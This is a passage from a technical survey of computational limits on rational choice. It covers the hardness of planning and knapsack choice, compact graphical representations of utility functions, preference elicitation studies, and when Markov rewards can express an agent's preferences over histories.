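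Approximate planning is also hard. Suppose an algorithm could always find a memoryless policy that earns at least 1% as much as the best one. In the question-and-answer world, we could set the reward to 200 for getting through all the conditions and 1 for failing. If success is possible, the algorithm must find a policy that earns at least 2, and only successful policies do, so it would solve 3-SAT. Lusena and colleagues show that even finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one in polynomial time would imply P = NP. For agents with memory, a fast algorithm that approximates the best expected reward to within any fixed percentage would imply P = PSPACE.

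These problems take a full list of states as input. When the input instead describes the world by its variables, as the house's ten features do, even an agent that sees everything may have no fast way to plan. Lusena and colleagues prove that getting within a fixed amount of the best possible total is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. However, the proof uses rewards too large to write out in full, and a fixed error is a very strict requirement when totals are that large.

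In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij applied results like these to psychology, arguing that approximating an intractable calculation is often intractable too. They were answering psychologists who model the mind as doing Bayesian inference and say that the brain avoids the intractability by approximating. The brain might still use an approximation algorithm, but the modeller has to say which restricted set of problems it solves quickly.

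### A complexity argument against Savage

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that Savage's axioms are implausible because obeying them takes too much computation. They begin with completeness. Ten goods form 1,024 possible bundles, which a shopper could sort with at most 9,217 comparisons. The paper puts the maximum at 102,247,563, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties allowed. Still, an American supermarket typically stocks more than 40,000 products, and nobody could sort all the possible bundles of those.

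A shopper might find the best bundle without ranking the rest, so the main argument is about choosing rather than ranking. The example is a knapsack problem, in which someone wants the most valuable set of items with a total weight of at most 265.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
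| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The items are listed in order of value per unit of weight. The greedy method adds them in that order until the next one doesn't fit. It packs the first five, which are worth 322 and leave 42 units of weight unused. The best choice is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Adding up the values in a given bag is easy, but finding the best bag is NP-hard in general. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that many economic decisions contain a knapsack problem or an equally hard problem.

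Economists often reply that people needn't do these calculations, because the theory only claims that they choose as if they did. Bossaerts and colleagues call this "a false defense". If someone's choices always match the theory, those choices are correct solutions to an intractable problem, and something must have produced them. This argument holds for an agent that matches the theory in every possible case, but an agent could still match it in the cases it meets, perhaps through good habits. The economist Modibo Camara has proved theorems about which utility functions a fast agent can maximise in every case.

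The paper's other objection is about learning. Suppose an agent wants to know which of ten securities will pay out, and gets signals about each that are right 70% of the time. After 30 signals about a given security, the majority is right with about 98% probability. Now suppose each security pays out if the corresponding item belongs in the best bag, and the agent learns by packing bags at random. There are 82 ways to fill the bag so that nothing more fits. If each is equally likely, 30 random tries find the best one only about 31% of the time. A 95% chance takes about 245 tries, so listing all 82 would be faster. (The paper gives 5% and 400, which don't follow from one chance in 82.)

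This shows that random search is a bad way to solve a knapsack problem, which a defender of Savage could accept. The deeper difficulty is that the agent has all the information it needs and is unsure only because it hasn't done the calculation. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of someone offering £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people are certain of, so the theory requires them to be confident of the answer too, but they aren't.

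### Are the problems people meet this hard?

Hardness results describe the worst case, and Lusena and colleagues say that existing planning algorithms are both fast and close to optimal in many cases. Researchers have identified several restrictions that make hard problems manageable:

- Exact inference is fast when the network is close to a tree, which a number called its treewidth measures. The chapter *Probabilistic Inference* explains that good algorithms get their speed from conditional independence.
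- Working out someone's goals from their actions is hard if they may have many goals at once, but becomes tractable if one combination is much more probable than the others.
- Some planning problems need very little memory. McCallum's maze, a standard test problem, needs one bit.
- If weights are whole numbers and the limit is small, a knapsack problem is easy. For 40,000 products and a limit of 265, a program can find the best bag by filling in a table with about 10.6 million entries.

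Agents can also make their own decisions easier. *Bounded Rationality* notes that someone who values sticking to a plan can usually maximise expected utility by following it, and needs to think again only after surprising news or a change in their values.

Bossaerts and colleagues accept that the worst case may be irrelevant to everyday choices, and they point to research on what makes individual cases hard. For several NP-complete problems, the hardest cases lie in a narrow range. Random 3-SAT problems, for example, are hardest at around 4.3 conditions per variable. With far fewer conditions there are many solutions, and with far more a contradiction soon turns up. Little is known about where everyday problems fall, but in the few areas researchers have studied, many real cases were hard.

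Murawski and Bossaerts tested people on knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. Participants had five minutes for each problem and earned more the closer they came to the best value. The researchers measured difficulty by k, the number of items a solver has to choose correctly before the greedy method can fill the rest of the bag. For the ten items above, k is 3. About 77% of participants found the best bag when k was 0, and about 7% did when k was 4. Participants put more effort into the harder problems but almost never used the full five minutes.

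This is good evidence that some problems are harder for people in a way complexity theorists can measure, but weaker evidence of a general limit on human computation. Participants' first choices resembled the greedy method, and k measures how badly that method fails, so the results may partly reflect their starting choices. A later study of two other problems measured difficulty by the structure of each case rather than by a particular algorithm, and also found that people did worse on harder cases.

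The success rates count only perfect answers, so someone who comes close to the best value still counts as a failure. The knapsack problem is easy to approximate, though Bossaerts and colleagues are right that many other problems are not. Trying every possible start of up to four items, filling the rest of each bag greedily and keeping the best result takes polynomial time and guarantees at least 80% of the best value. The knapsack results are therefore evidence against the claim that people maximise exactly, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they come close.

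### Can anyone compute the utilities?

An economist who wants to predict someone's choices needs that person's utility function. With infinitely many outcomes, the usual proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that each outcome has a utility but gives no procedure for finding it.

Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* gives a procedure that, in a large class of cases, lets a computer calculate the utility of any outcome to any number of decimal places. A computer must be able to approximate the outcomes to any precision, as it can approximate real numbers with fractions. The preferences must be complete, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions and vary continuously. For any simple gamble, one algorithm must list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another must list everything the agent likes strictly less.

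The procedure narrows each utility down from both sides. For the earlier dinner with a utility of 0.7, the program waits until the lists show that dinner is better than a 69% chance of the concert and worse than a 71% chance, then does the same with 69.9% and 70.1%, and so on. Strict preferences alone give the number to any precision, even though the program may never confirm that dinner and the 70% gamble are exactly equal, because a tie never appears on either list.

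Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If a computer can calculate the utility function, and the set of outcomes is compact in a sense that a computer can verify, then the preferences the function generates satisfy the theorem's conditions. It is still an open question whether the converse holds without the compactness condition, and whether Savage's theorem has a computable version. The procedure may be far too slow to use, because Lopez-Wild sets no limit on its running time and leaves the search for efficient algorithms to future work.

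## Which independence judgements shorten a utility function?

Pollock's database is small because it adds up the values of a combination's parts and stores an exception only where the sum is wrong. Decision theorists have worked out exactly which preferences make the sum right. Probability theory has one standard notion of conditional independence, but *Directed expected utility networks* (2016) notes that utility has several. These notions differ in how much they restrict the agent's preferences and in how much they shorten the utility function.

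### Utility independence

A group of variables X is utility independent of the remaining variables Y if the agent's preferences between gambles on X stay the same whatever values Y is fixed at. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first presented in 1995) gives the example of an agent that cares only about health and wealth. Its utility is 5 if it has both, 2 if it is only healthy, 1 if it is only wealthy and 0 if it is neither. It prefers the gamble with the better chance of health whether it is rich or poor, so health is utility independent of wealth. Wealth is utility independent of health for the same reason.

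The condition is stricter for variables with more than two values. Suppose that when the agent is rich, it finds fair health exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of good health and a 40% chance of poor health. It must then also find fair health exactly as good as that gamble when it is poor.

X is utility independent of Y exactly when the agent has a utility function of the form

u = f(Y) + g(Y)·h(X), where g is always positive.

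In the example, h is 1 if the agent is healthy and 0 if not. When the agent is poor, f is 0 and g is 2, and when it is wealthy, f is 1 and g is 4. Wealth therefore doubles the value of health, but it could never make health undesirable, because g can't be negative.

If every group of variables is utility independent of the remaining variables, the utility function is either a sum of one-variable functions or a product of such functions plus a constant. The utility function for health and wealth has the product form: u = (1 + 2H)(1 + W) − 1, where H and W are 1 if the agent is healthy or wealthy and 0 otherwise. If only single variables are utility independent of the rest, the formula may need a separate constant for every possible group of variables. For ten two-valued variables, that is 1,023 constants, almost as many as the 1,024 utilities in a full table.

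Some simple preferences don't fit even this longer formula. *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2005) describes a diner who prefers lamb to vegetables when drinking red wine but likes them equally when drinking white. The diner's preferences over food depend on the wine, and that isn't irrational.

### Additive independence

Groups of variables are additively independent if the agent cares only about the probabilities for each group taken separately, known as the marginals, and not about how the groups are correlated. Bacchus and Grove test this with two gambles on health and wealth:

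| Outcome | Utility | Probability in gamble 1 | Probability in gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Only healthy | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only wealthy | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both gambles give the agent a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth. But the first has an expected utility of 2 and the second has 2.5, because the agent places extra value on having both. Health and wealth are therefore not additively independent, although each is utility independent of the other.

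Additive independence holds exactly when the utility function is a sum with one term per group, such as f₁(H) + f₂(W). Shoham (2013) points out in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* that the example becomes additive if we change the 5 to a 3. Health then adds 2 and wealth adds 1, each regardless of the other. With the original numbers, the interaction between health and wealth is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2 units.

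A sum over ten two-valued variables needs only 20 numbers, but Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, say that preferences are rarely fully additive in practice. In their example, a firm buying hard drives may value fast access more on a large drive than on a small one, and a strong warranty may partly make up for poor reliability.

### Conditional additive independence

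Two groups X and Y are conditionally additively independent given a third group Z if they are additively independent whenever Z is held fixed. The three groups together must include every variable. The condition holds exactly when the utility function has the form

u = f₁(X, Z) + f₂(Z, Y).

In Gonzales and Perny's example, a diner's best starter depends on the main course, and so does the best wine, but once the main course is settled, the starter and the wine contribute separately. Dessert doesn't interact with anything. With five choices of each, there are 625 possible meals, but the diner's utilities can be stored as 55 numbers: 25 for starter and main course, 25 for main course and wine, and five for dessert.

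Conditional additive independence also explains when Pollock's rule for overlapping entries works. The rule gives the correct value for ice cream with both chocolate sauce and a pickle exactly when the sauce and the pickle don't interact, given that there is ice cream.

### Reading the terms from a graph

Bacchus and Grove's main result is that an undirected graph can represent all of an agent's conditional additive independencies. Each variable is a point, and some pairs of points are linked. X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z exactly when every path from X to Y passes through Z. The utility function is then a sum with one term for each clique, which is a set of variables that are all linked to each other. A clique contained in a larger one doesn't need its own term, because that term can be added to the larger clique's.

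We can see why this works by choosing a reference value for each variable, such as "not healthy" and "not wealthy". We can then split any utility function into a constant, a contribution from each single variable, an interaction for each pair, another for each trio, and so on. Each interaction is what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the smaller groups. For health and wealth, the constant is 0, the single contributions are 2 and 1, and the interaction is 2. Each choice of reference values gives exactly one such split.

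Two variables are linked if some nonzero interaction includes both. If Z separates X from Y, no variable in X is linked to one in Y, so every nonzero interaction fits into either f₁(X, Z) or f₂(Z, Y), and X and Y are conditionally additively independent. Conversely, if the utility function is a sum f₁(X, Z) + f₂(Z, Y), splitting the two terms into interactions can't produce one that includes variables from both X and Y. There are then no links between X and Y, so Z separates them.

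The clique result follows from the same construction. The variables in a nonzero interaction are all linked to each other, so they lie in one clique, and we can add the interaction to that clique's term. Bacchus and Grove prove the separation result differently, by checking five conditions that Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz had shown to be enough for such a graph to exist.

Researchers call such a graph a Markov network, and they also use Markov networks for probabilities. Conditional additive independence always has an exact Markov network, but some patterns of probabilistic independence do not.

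### What a chain saves

Suppose ten rooms lie along a corridor, and the owner can paint each one white or blue. The owner cares about each room's colour and how it goes with the next room's, but not how it goes with the colours of rooms further away. In the graph, each room is linked only to its neighbours, so the largest cliques are the nine neighbouring pairs. Each pair has four possible colour combinations, so the owner's utility function is a sum of nine tables of four numbers. That makes 36 numbers, instead of the 1,024 in a single table for all ten rooms. A hundred rooms would need 396 numbers instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

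Even 36 is more than necessary, because the tables overlap. If we add 5 to both entries for "room 2 is blue" in the first table and subtract 5 from both in the second, no total changes. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013) gives a way to count the parameters without this duplication. The corridor needs one constant, one number for each of the ten rooms and one for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, which makes 20.

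The short form also makes expected utility easier to calculate. Suppose the painter sometimes mixes up the colours, so the owner faces a gamble over all 1,024 outcomes. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the owner can treat each table separately. In the first table, all outcomes with the same colours in rooms 1 and 2 have the same entry, and their probabilities add up to the probability of that pair of colours. The expected utility is therefore

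E[u] = Σᵢ Σ P(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁)·fᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁),

where the first sum runs over the nine pairs of rooms and the second over each pair's four colour combinations. The owner needs 36 probabilities instead of 1,024.

Inferring those probabilities from a Bayesian network can still be intractable. Many inference programs group the variables into clusters and keep a table of probabilities for each cluster. Bacchus and Grove explain that if each clique of the utility graph fits inside one of these clusters, finding the expected utility takes little computation beyond that needed for the probabilities. Otherwise the program has to enlarge some clusters, which can take much more computation, so the method saves the most work when the utility graph and the Bayesian network are similar.

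A product of one-variable functions is as short as a sum, but it doesn't simplify expected utility in the same way. The expected value of a product generally depends on how the variables are correlated, as in the two gambles on health and wealth.

### Structure that the graph misses

Suppose a host has to fill three seats at dinner and cares only about how well each pair of guests gets on. If x, y and z are the guests in the three seats, the utility function is f₁(x, y) + f₂(y, z) + f₃(x, z). Every two seats interact, so the graph is a triangle, and its only maximal clique contains all three variables. A utility function with no structure at all would have the same graph. With ten seats and two candidates for each, 45 tables of four numbers would be enough, but a single table based on the graph would need 1,024.

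A broader notion, generalised additive independence, covers such cases. It applies to a list of groups of variables, which may overlap, and holds when the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the values of each group. This happens exactly when the utility function is a sum with one term for each group, a form that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn obtained in 1967. Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could discover such a list directly, because the condition is a single claim about all the variables. They recommend looking for simpler conditional independencies instead, even though these miss some of the structure.

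### Utility networks

Researchers proposed several other networks in the years after Bacchus and Grove's paper. Shoham wanted a version of Bayesian networks for utility alone. Shoham's utility networks use "factors", each of which adds a fixed amount of satisfaction when present. If these amounts are scaled to total 1, they obey the same arithmetic as probabilities.

Suppose someone gets 10% of their satisfaction from a Rolls-Royce, 20% from a Maserati and 70% from a Ford. If we learn that British cars give them no pleasure, the Ford's share rises to 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. This is like conditioning a probability on evidence, but the evidence is about the person's values rather than the world.

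The arrows in a utility network stand for purposes. For example, a love of art makes someone value visiting a museum and owning a painting, and they value money because they want to own the painting. Existing methods for Bayesian networks work on utility networks without changes, but a utility network cannot directly represent interactions. For the original health and wealth example, we would have to add a third factor, "being both healthy and wealthy", worth 2 units before scaling. Shoham shows that some set of factors can reproduce any utility function, but in the worst case the number of factors grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. Shoham leaves open whether people would find factors intuitive.

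### Expected utility networks

La Mura and Shoham (2013), in *Expected Utility Networks*, replace sums with ratios. They choose a reference outcome and ask by what factor utility changes when one variable moves away from its reference value while the others stay fixed. Two variables are independent if neither variable's factor depends on the other. They compare two sets of utilities:

| | Neither | Only wealthy | Only healthy | Both |
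|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In case 1, health triples the agent's utility whether or not the agent is wealthy, so health and wealth are independent in this sense. In case 2, they are not, because health triples utility for a poor agent but only doubles it for a wealthy one. Health and wealth are additively independent only in case 2, where health adds the same amount of utility whether or not the agent is wealthy.

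An expected utility network has two kinds of link between the same variables, one for probabilities and one for utilities. If a group of variables A separates B from C along both kinds of link, then, given A, the agent can decide about B without knowing anything about C. La Mura and Shoham suggest that two simpler agents, each handling one part, could together do as well as a single agent that handles everything.

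Both kinds of separation are necessary. In case 1, if health and wealth each have a 50% chance and are independent, expected utility is the product of their two averages, 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the agent always gets both or neither, expected utility is 3.5, which no longer equals that product.

The weakness of this approach is that utility ratios depend on where we put zero. Case 1 is Bacchus and Grove's example with 1 added to every utility, which changes none of the agent's preferences. If we add 2 instead, the utilities become 2, 3, 4 and 7. Health now doubles a poor agent's utility but multiplies a wealthy agent's by 7/3, so the independence no longer holds.

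La Mura and Shoham require all utilities to be positive and fix the scale and zero by convention. They think it is natural to ask people about ratios, but case 1 counts as independent under only one choice of zero. They also leave open how efficiently a program could calculate with these networks.

### UCP-networks

When a utility function is a sum of small terms, scoring an outcome is easy and calculating an expected utility is often easy, but finding the best outcome can still be hard. In the earlier example, the host's friends toss coins to decide whether to come to dinner. Suppose the host gets one point for each condition that holds, and each condition rules out one of the eight combinations of three friends coming or staying home. Each condition then holds with probability 7/8, so with 100 conditions the expected score is 87.5. But if the host chooses the guests, finding the list with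 the highest score is NP-hard, because it would show whether any list meets all the conditions.

*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) restricts the utility function so that the best outcome is easy to find. It adds numbers to the preference rules of a CP-net. Each variable has a table that assigns a number to each of its values, given its parents' values, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the entries that match it.

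The restriction is that each variable must dominate its children. Moving to a better value must gain at least as much in the variable's own table as it could lose in its children's tables. For example, a diner might score a meal as follows:

- Fish gets 10 and meat gets 4.
- With fish, white wine adds 3 and red adds 0.
- With meat, red wine adds 5 and white adds 1.

Switching from meat to fish gains 6 points for the food and loses at most 5 for the wine, so food dominates wine. The diner is therefore sure to get the best meal, fish with white wine, by choosing the food first and then the wine. In larger networks, a program goes through the variables in order and picks the best value for each, given its parents' values, which takes time proportional to the size of the network. If fish scored only 8, the diner would prefer meat whenever the wine was red, and the network would no longer qualify.

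Some simple preferences don't fit any UCP-network. Suppose fish with white wine has a utility of 9, fish with red has 1, meat with white has 2 and meat with red has 8. The better wine depends on the food and the better food depends on the wine, so neither can come first in the network. We could merge them into one variable with four values, but merging many variables brings back the large tables that the network was meant to avoid.

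The method can also fail when only some combinations are possible. It still works if some variables have fixed values, but not if the choices must fit a budget. In the knapsack problem, the values of the items add up, so a UCP-network with no arrows can represent them, but finding the most valuable set of items that fits is still NP-hard.

### Who vouches for the independencies?

Splitting an arbitrary utility function for ten two-valued variables gives 1,024 numbers. The chain graph for the ten rooms allows only 20 of them to be nonzero, so it assumes that the other 1,004 are exactly zero. Without further assumptions, checking them all would mean eliciting the whole table, so in practice somebody has to judge which variables interact.

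Bacchus and Grove think people are fairly good at judging whether one thing is relevant to another, but Chajewska and Koller conclude that people find it much harder to understand how a utility function splits into parts than how a probability distribution does. Their reason is that we can ask how probable rain is without mentioning anything else, while the utility of a single feature usually has no meaning until we make assumptions about the others.

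It is hard to ask people about individual terms of the sum for the same reason. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) consider two terms that share a variable. One term is 10 for one setting of that variable and 5 for another. We can swap these values and adjust the other term so that every total stays the same, so the term's values don't show which setting the person prefers.

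The solution is to choose a small group of variables and fix any others that share a term with them at reference values. The program can then ask the person to compare gambles on that group while ignoring everything else. It still needs to ask a few questions about complete outcomes, at most two per term, to put the terms on a common scale.

These questions assume that people maximise expected utility. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* notes strong psychological evidence that people systematically depart from this assumption, and shows that standard elicitation can conflict with a leading alternative model of risky choice. An apparent interaction between two variables might therefore come from how someone treats probabilities rather than from what they value. Engel and Wellman avoid gambles by asking about money. If a firm would pay the same extra amount for a faster drive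 whatever the warranty, the two features contribute separately to what it would pay. This method works only for things that people are willing to put a price on.

### What elicitation studies found

Instead of asking people about independence directly, researchers can look for it in their answers about particular outcomes. Chajewska and Koller, in work first presented in 2000, used interviews with women deciding about prenatal tests. Each outcome combined five variables: the test, whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she could have a later pregnancy. There were 108 outcomes, or 66 after removing the least likely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so even the shorter list would have taken more than six hours.

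The analysis covered 51 women who had each rated 22 outcomes by two methods. Earlier researchers had looked for simple sums in databases like this and rarely found any. Chajewska and Koller allowed terms to overlap and let different groups of women have different structures. For both rating methods, the best model they tried had three groups, and models scored higher when the groups had different structures than when they shared one. Some interactions made intuitive sense, such as the one between losing a pregnancy and being able to have another.

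This is some evidence that people's utilities have structure and that one graph may not suit everybody. But Chajewska and Koller say they have too little data to establish the true structure. In their simulations of populations with two groups, the program always reported one fully additive group and one group with no independencies when it was given only 10 to 100 people, whatever the true structure was. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structure right or nearly right.

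Knowing the structure in advance can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a car-rental problem with 26 variables and about 62 billion possible cars. Eliciting an arbitrary ranking of these would take more than two trillion yes/no questions. The utility function had 13 terms, none with more than five variables, and 378 parameters. The program chose each question by the expected improvement in its recommendation. After 50 questions, it had cut the gap between its recommendation and the best car by at least half. Random questions cut the gap by at most 20% after 100.

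However, the users in this test were simulated. They answered every question consistently, and the program started with information about which variables interacted and how to put the terms on a common scale. A follow-up paper, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), also takes the structure as given and leaves experiments with people to later work. The results are good evidence that a known structure makes elicitation much faster, but they don't show how to find that structure.

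Larger terms also quickly become impractical to elicit. With five values per variable, a term with three variables has 125 entries and one with four has 625. Gonzales and Perny think it is unreasonable to elicit terms with more than three variables.

### When independence holds only roughly

An agent may ignore a weak interaction to keep its utility function short. Boutilier and colleagues show that if the values of the ignored term span a range of ε, leaving it out can change the difference between two options' expected utilities by at most ε. So an option that leads by more than ε without the term is still the best with it. If the agent ignores several terms, their ranges add up, so many weak interactions can together matter as much as one strong one.

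The health and wealth example shows how an additive approximation can lead to a worse choice. The closest additive utilities to 5, 2, 1 and 0 are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, each off by 0.5. Suppose the agent can choose between two gambles. The first gives a 50% chance of both health and wealth and a 50% chance of neither. The second gives a 50% chance of health alone and a 50% chance of wealth alone. Under the approximate utilities, both gambles have an expected utility of 2, so the agent might choose the second. Under the true utilities, the first is worth 2.5 and the second only 1.5. Choosing the second therefore loses a fifth of the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, although each approximate utility was off by only a tenth of that difference.

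Engel and Wellman measured this kind of loss in simulated auctions in which suppliers compete to meet a buyer's requirements. They generated random utility functions with overlapping terms, approximated them with simple sums, and ran the auctions with both versions. Under most circumstances, the auctions that allowed interactions produced a significantly higher surplus, which is the buyer's value for the chosen product minus the supplier's cost. Because the utility functions were random, the simulations show how much surplus can be lost by ignoring interactions, but not how strong interactions are in real buyers' preferences.

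## When can a ranking of histories be replaced by rewards at each step?

Independence between variables shortens a utility function for a single time, but the number of histories also grows with the number of steps. Engineers usually assign a reward to each transition, as in a Markov decision process, so that they don't have to rank histories. A transition consists of a state, the agent's action and the next state. For the house with ten features and four possible actions, the reward table has about 4.2 million entries, no matter how many hours the agent acts.

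The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, the reward, captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest transition, and non-Markov if it also depends on earlier ones. Whether Markov rewards are enough to represent an agent's preferences depends on how earlier transitions affect those preferences.

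### When the past doesn't change the ranking of futures

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, applied to gambles over finite histories. These give one number per history, which saves nothing. They then add a fifth condition, memorylessness. Suppose the agent has reached a state s by some path τ, and L and M are two gambles on what happens next. Memorylessness requires that

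τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M,

where τ·L means τ followed by L. The agent ranks its possible futures as if it had started in s.

Preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when they have a utility function of the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ),

where t is the first transition, τ is now the rest of the history, and m(t) is positive. The empty history has utility 0. The agent therefore needs two numbers per transition: a reward r, and a multiplier m that applies to everything afterwards. The utility of three transitions is r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃).

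The proof uses the fact that a utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. For a fixed transition t, we can score a future L by u(L) or by u(t·L). Both scores rank all gambles on the future the same way because of memorylessness, so u(t·L) = m(t)u(L) + r(t), where m(t) is the positive change of scale and r(t) is the shift. Conversely, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes a ranking, so every utility function of this form is memoryless.

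### When a plain sum is enough

The usual sum of rewards requires every multiplier to be 1, and memorylessness doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a cold at the start of a holiday lowers a traveller's utility by 1 and halves the value of everything afterwards. The traveller still ranks the remaining activities the same way. Now suppose a good holiday worth 10 and a dull one worth 2 are equally likely, and the cold must come before one of them. If it comes before the good one, expected utility is ½(−1 + 5) + ½(2) = 3. If it comes before the dull one, expected utility is ½(−1 + 1) + ½(10) = 5. A plain sum would give 5.5 either way.

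Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the stronger condition additivity. It applies to two gambles that have the same chance of starting with a certain path. If we replace that path in both gambles with another that ends in the same state, the agent's preference between them must stay the same, whatever else they contain. A plain sum of Markov rewards can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they meet this condition and von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

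An even stricter condition is that only the first and last states of a history matter, as in chess but not in figure skating. We can then assign one number to each state and calculate a history's utility as the number for its last state minus the number for its first.

### How the reward hypothesis fares

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach almost the same formula without assuming that the agent sees the state of the world. Their histories are sequences of observations and actions. Their fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting a transition t before two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. They express this as indifference between gambles. If γ(t) is 1, for example, an agent facing two equally likely histories doesn't mind which one t comes before. The traveller with the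 cold does mind, but still meets the condition with γ(t) = ½.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet the five conditions exactly when u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for some Markov reward r, and they provide a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Unlike the multiplier m in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's result, γ can't exceed 1, which would make later events count for more, but it can be 0, which makes everything after a transition irrelevant, as at the end of a game. They say that their condition becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ can be any number from 0 upwards, but this holds only for γ above 0, because a factor of 0 makes the agent indifferent between all later events, and memorylessness requires it to keep its preferences.

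Without the fifth condition, we can still define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards always add up to the total utility, but calculating them may require remembering the entire history.

When the conditions hold, eliciting the rewards is feasible. In Bowling and colleagues' algorithm, the user sorts a set of short histories, which consists of every single observation–action pair, every history with the same pair twice in a row, and the empty history. For the house with four actions, there are 8,193 of these, which merge sort can order with at most about 98,000 comparisons. At one comparison per second, this takes a little over a day. Further questions about gambles determine the numerical values of the rewards. The published formula for γ divides by the reward, so a pair with zero reward needs a different test.

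These theorems assume that the agent can compare any two gambles over finite histories, but it may still be unable to compare two policies that never end. Bowling and colleagues say that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, it is never behind. Suppose one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and another earns 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, .... The lead changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this way of comparing policies natural but only one of several.

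### Preferences that no Markov reward captures

Suppose someone puts on a left sock and then a right one, each black or white, and only wants them to match. If the state records only which foot is next, a Markov reward consists of four numbers, one for each colour on each foot. The totals for the two matching pairs add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the totals for the two mixed pairs. The matching pairs therefore can't both score higher than both mixed pairs.

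Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that rewards at each step cannot always express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of histories. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. But Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a single desired policy can be expressed by a reward of +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other.

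Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the world and the task. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm looks for rewards that make them all equally good and better than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. A ranking of histories may have exponentially many entries, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the task can still be slow. If the rewards must come from a finite list of values, a version of the problem is NP-hard.

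Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that failures aren't limited to contrived examples, although real tasks are seldom random sets of policies. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds even when no single reward works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will act.

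An agent's attitude to risk can also make its best choice depend on past payments. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1, and values its total at the mean minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 is worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment guarantees a total of 1, so it is worth 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to their fifth condition and suggest adding information to the state. If the state includes the first payment, a Markov reward can make choosing the opposite the best policy.

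But no reward can reproduce the agent's whole ranking, because the variance penalty also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. The agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but prefers a certain 0 to a 50% chance of 1, which it values at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Maximising one total while keeping the expected value of another above a limit can violate independence too.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks with several objectives or with attitudes to risk. Several rewards together can express some tasks that one cannot. For the socks, one reward could give +1 for a black left sock and −1 for a black right one, and a second could reverse the signs. A pair matches exactly when neither total is negative. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several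 Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, but they only separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

### Adding the relevant past to the state

When the only problem is that the past matters, the agent can store the relevant part of it in the state. If the state includes the colour of the left sock, a reward for matching is Markov. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of rewarding an agent only the first time it achieves a goal, which takes one extra bit to record whether it has already done so.

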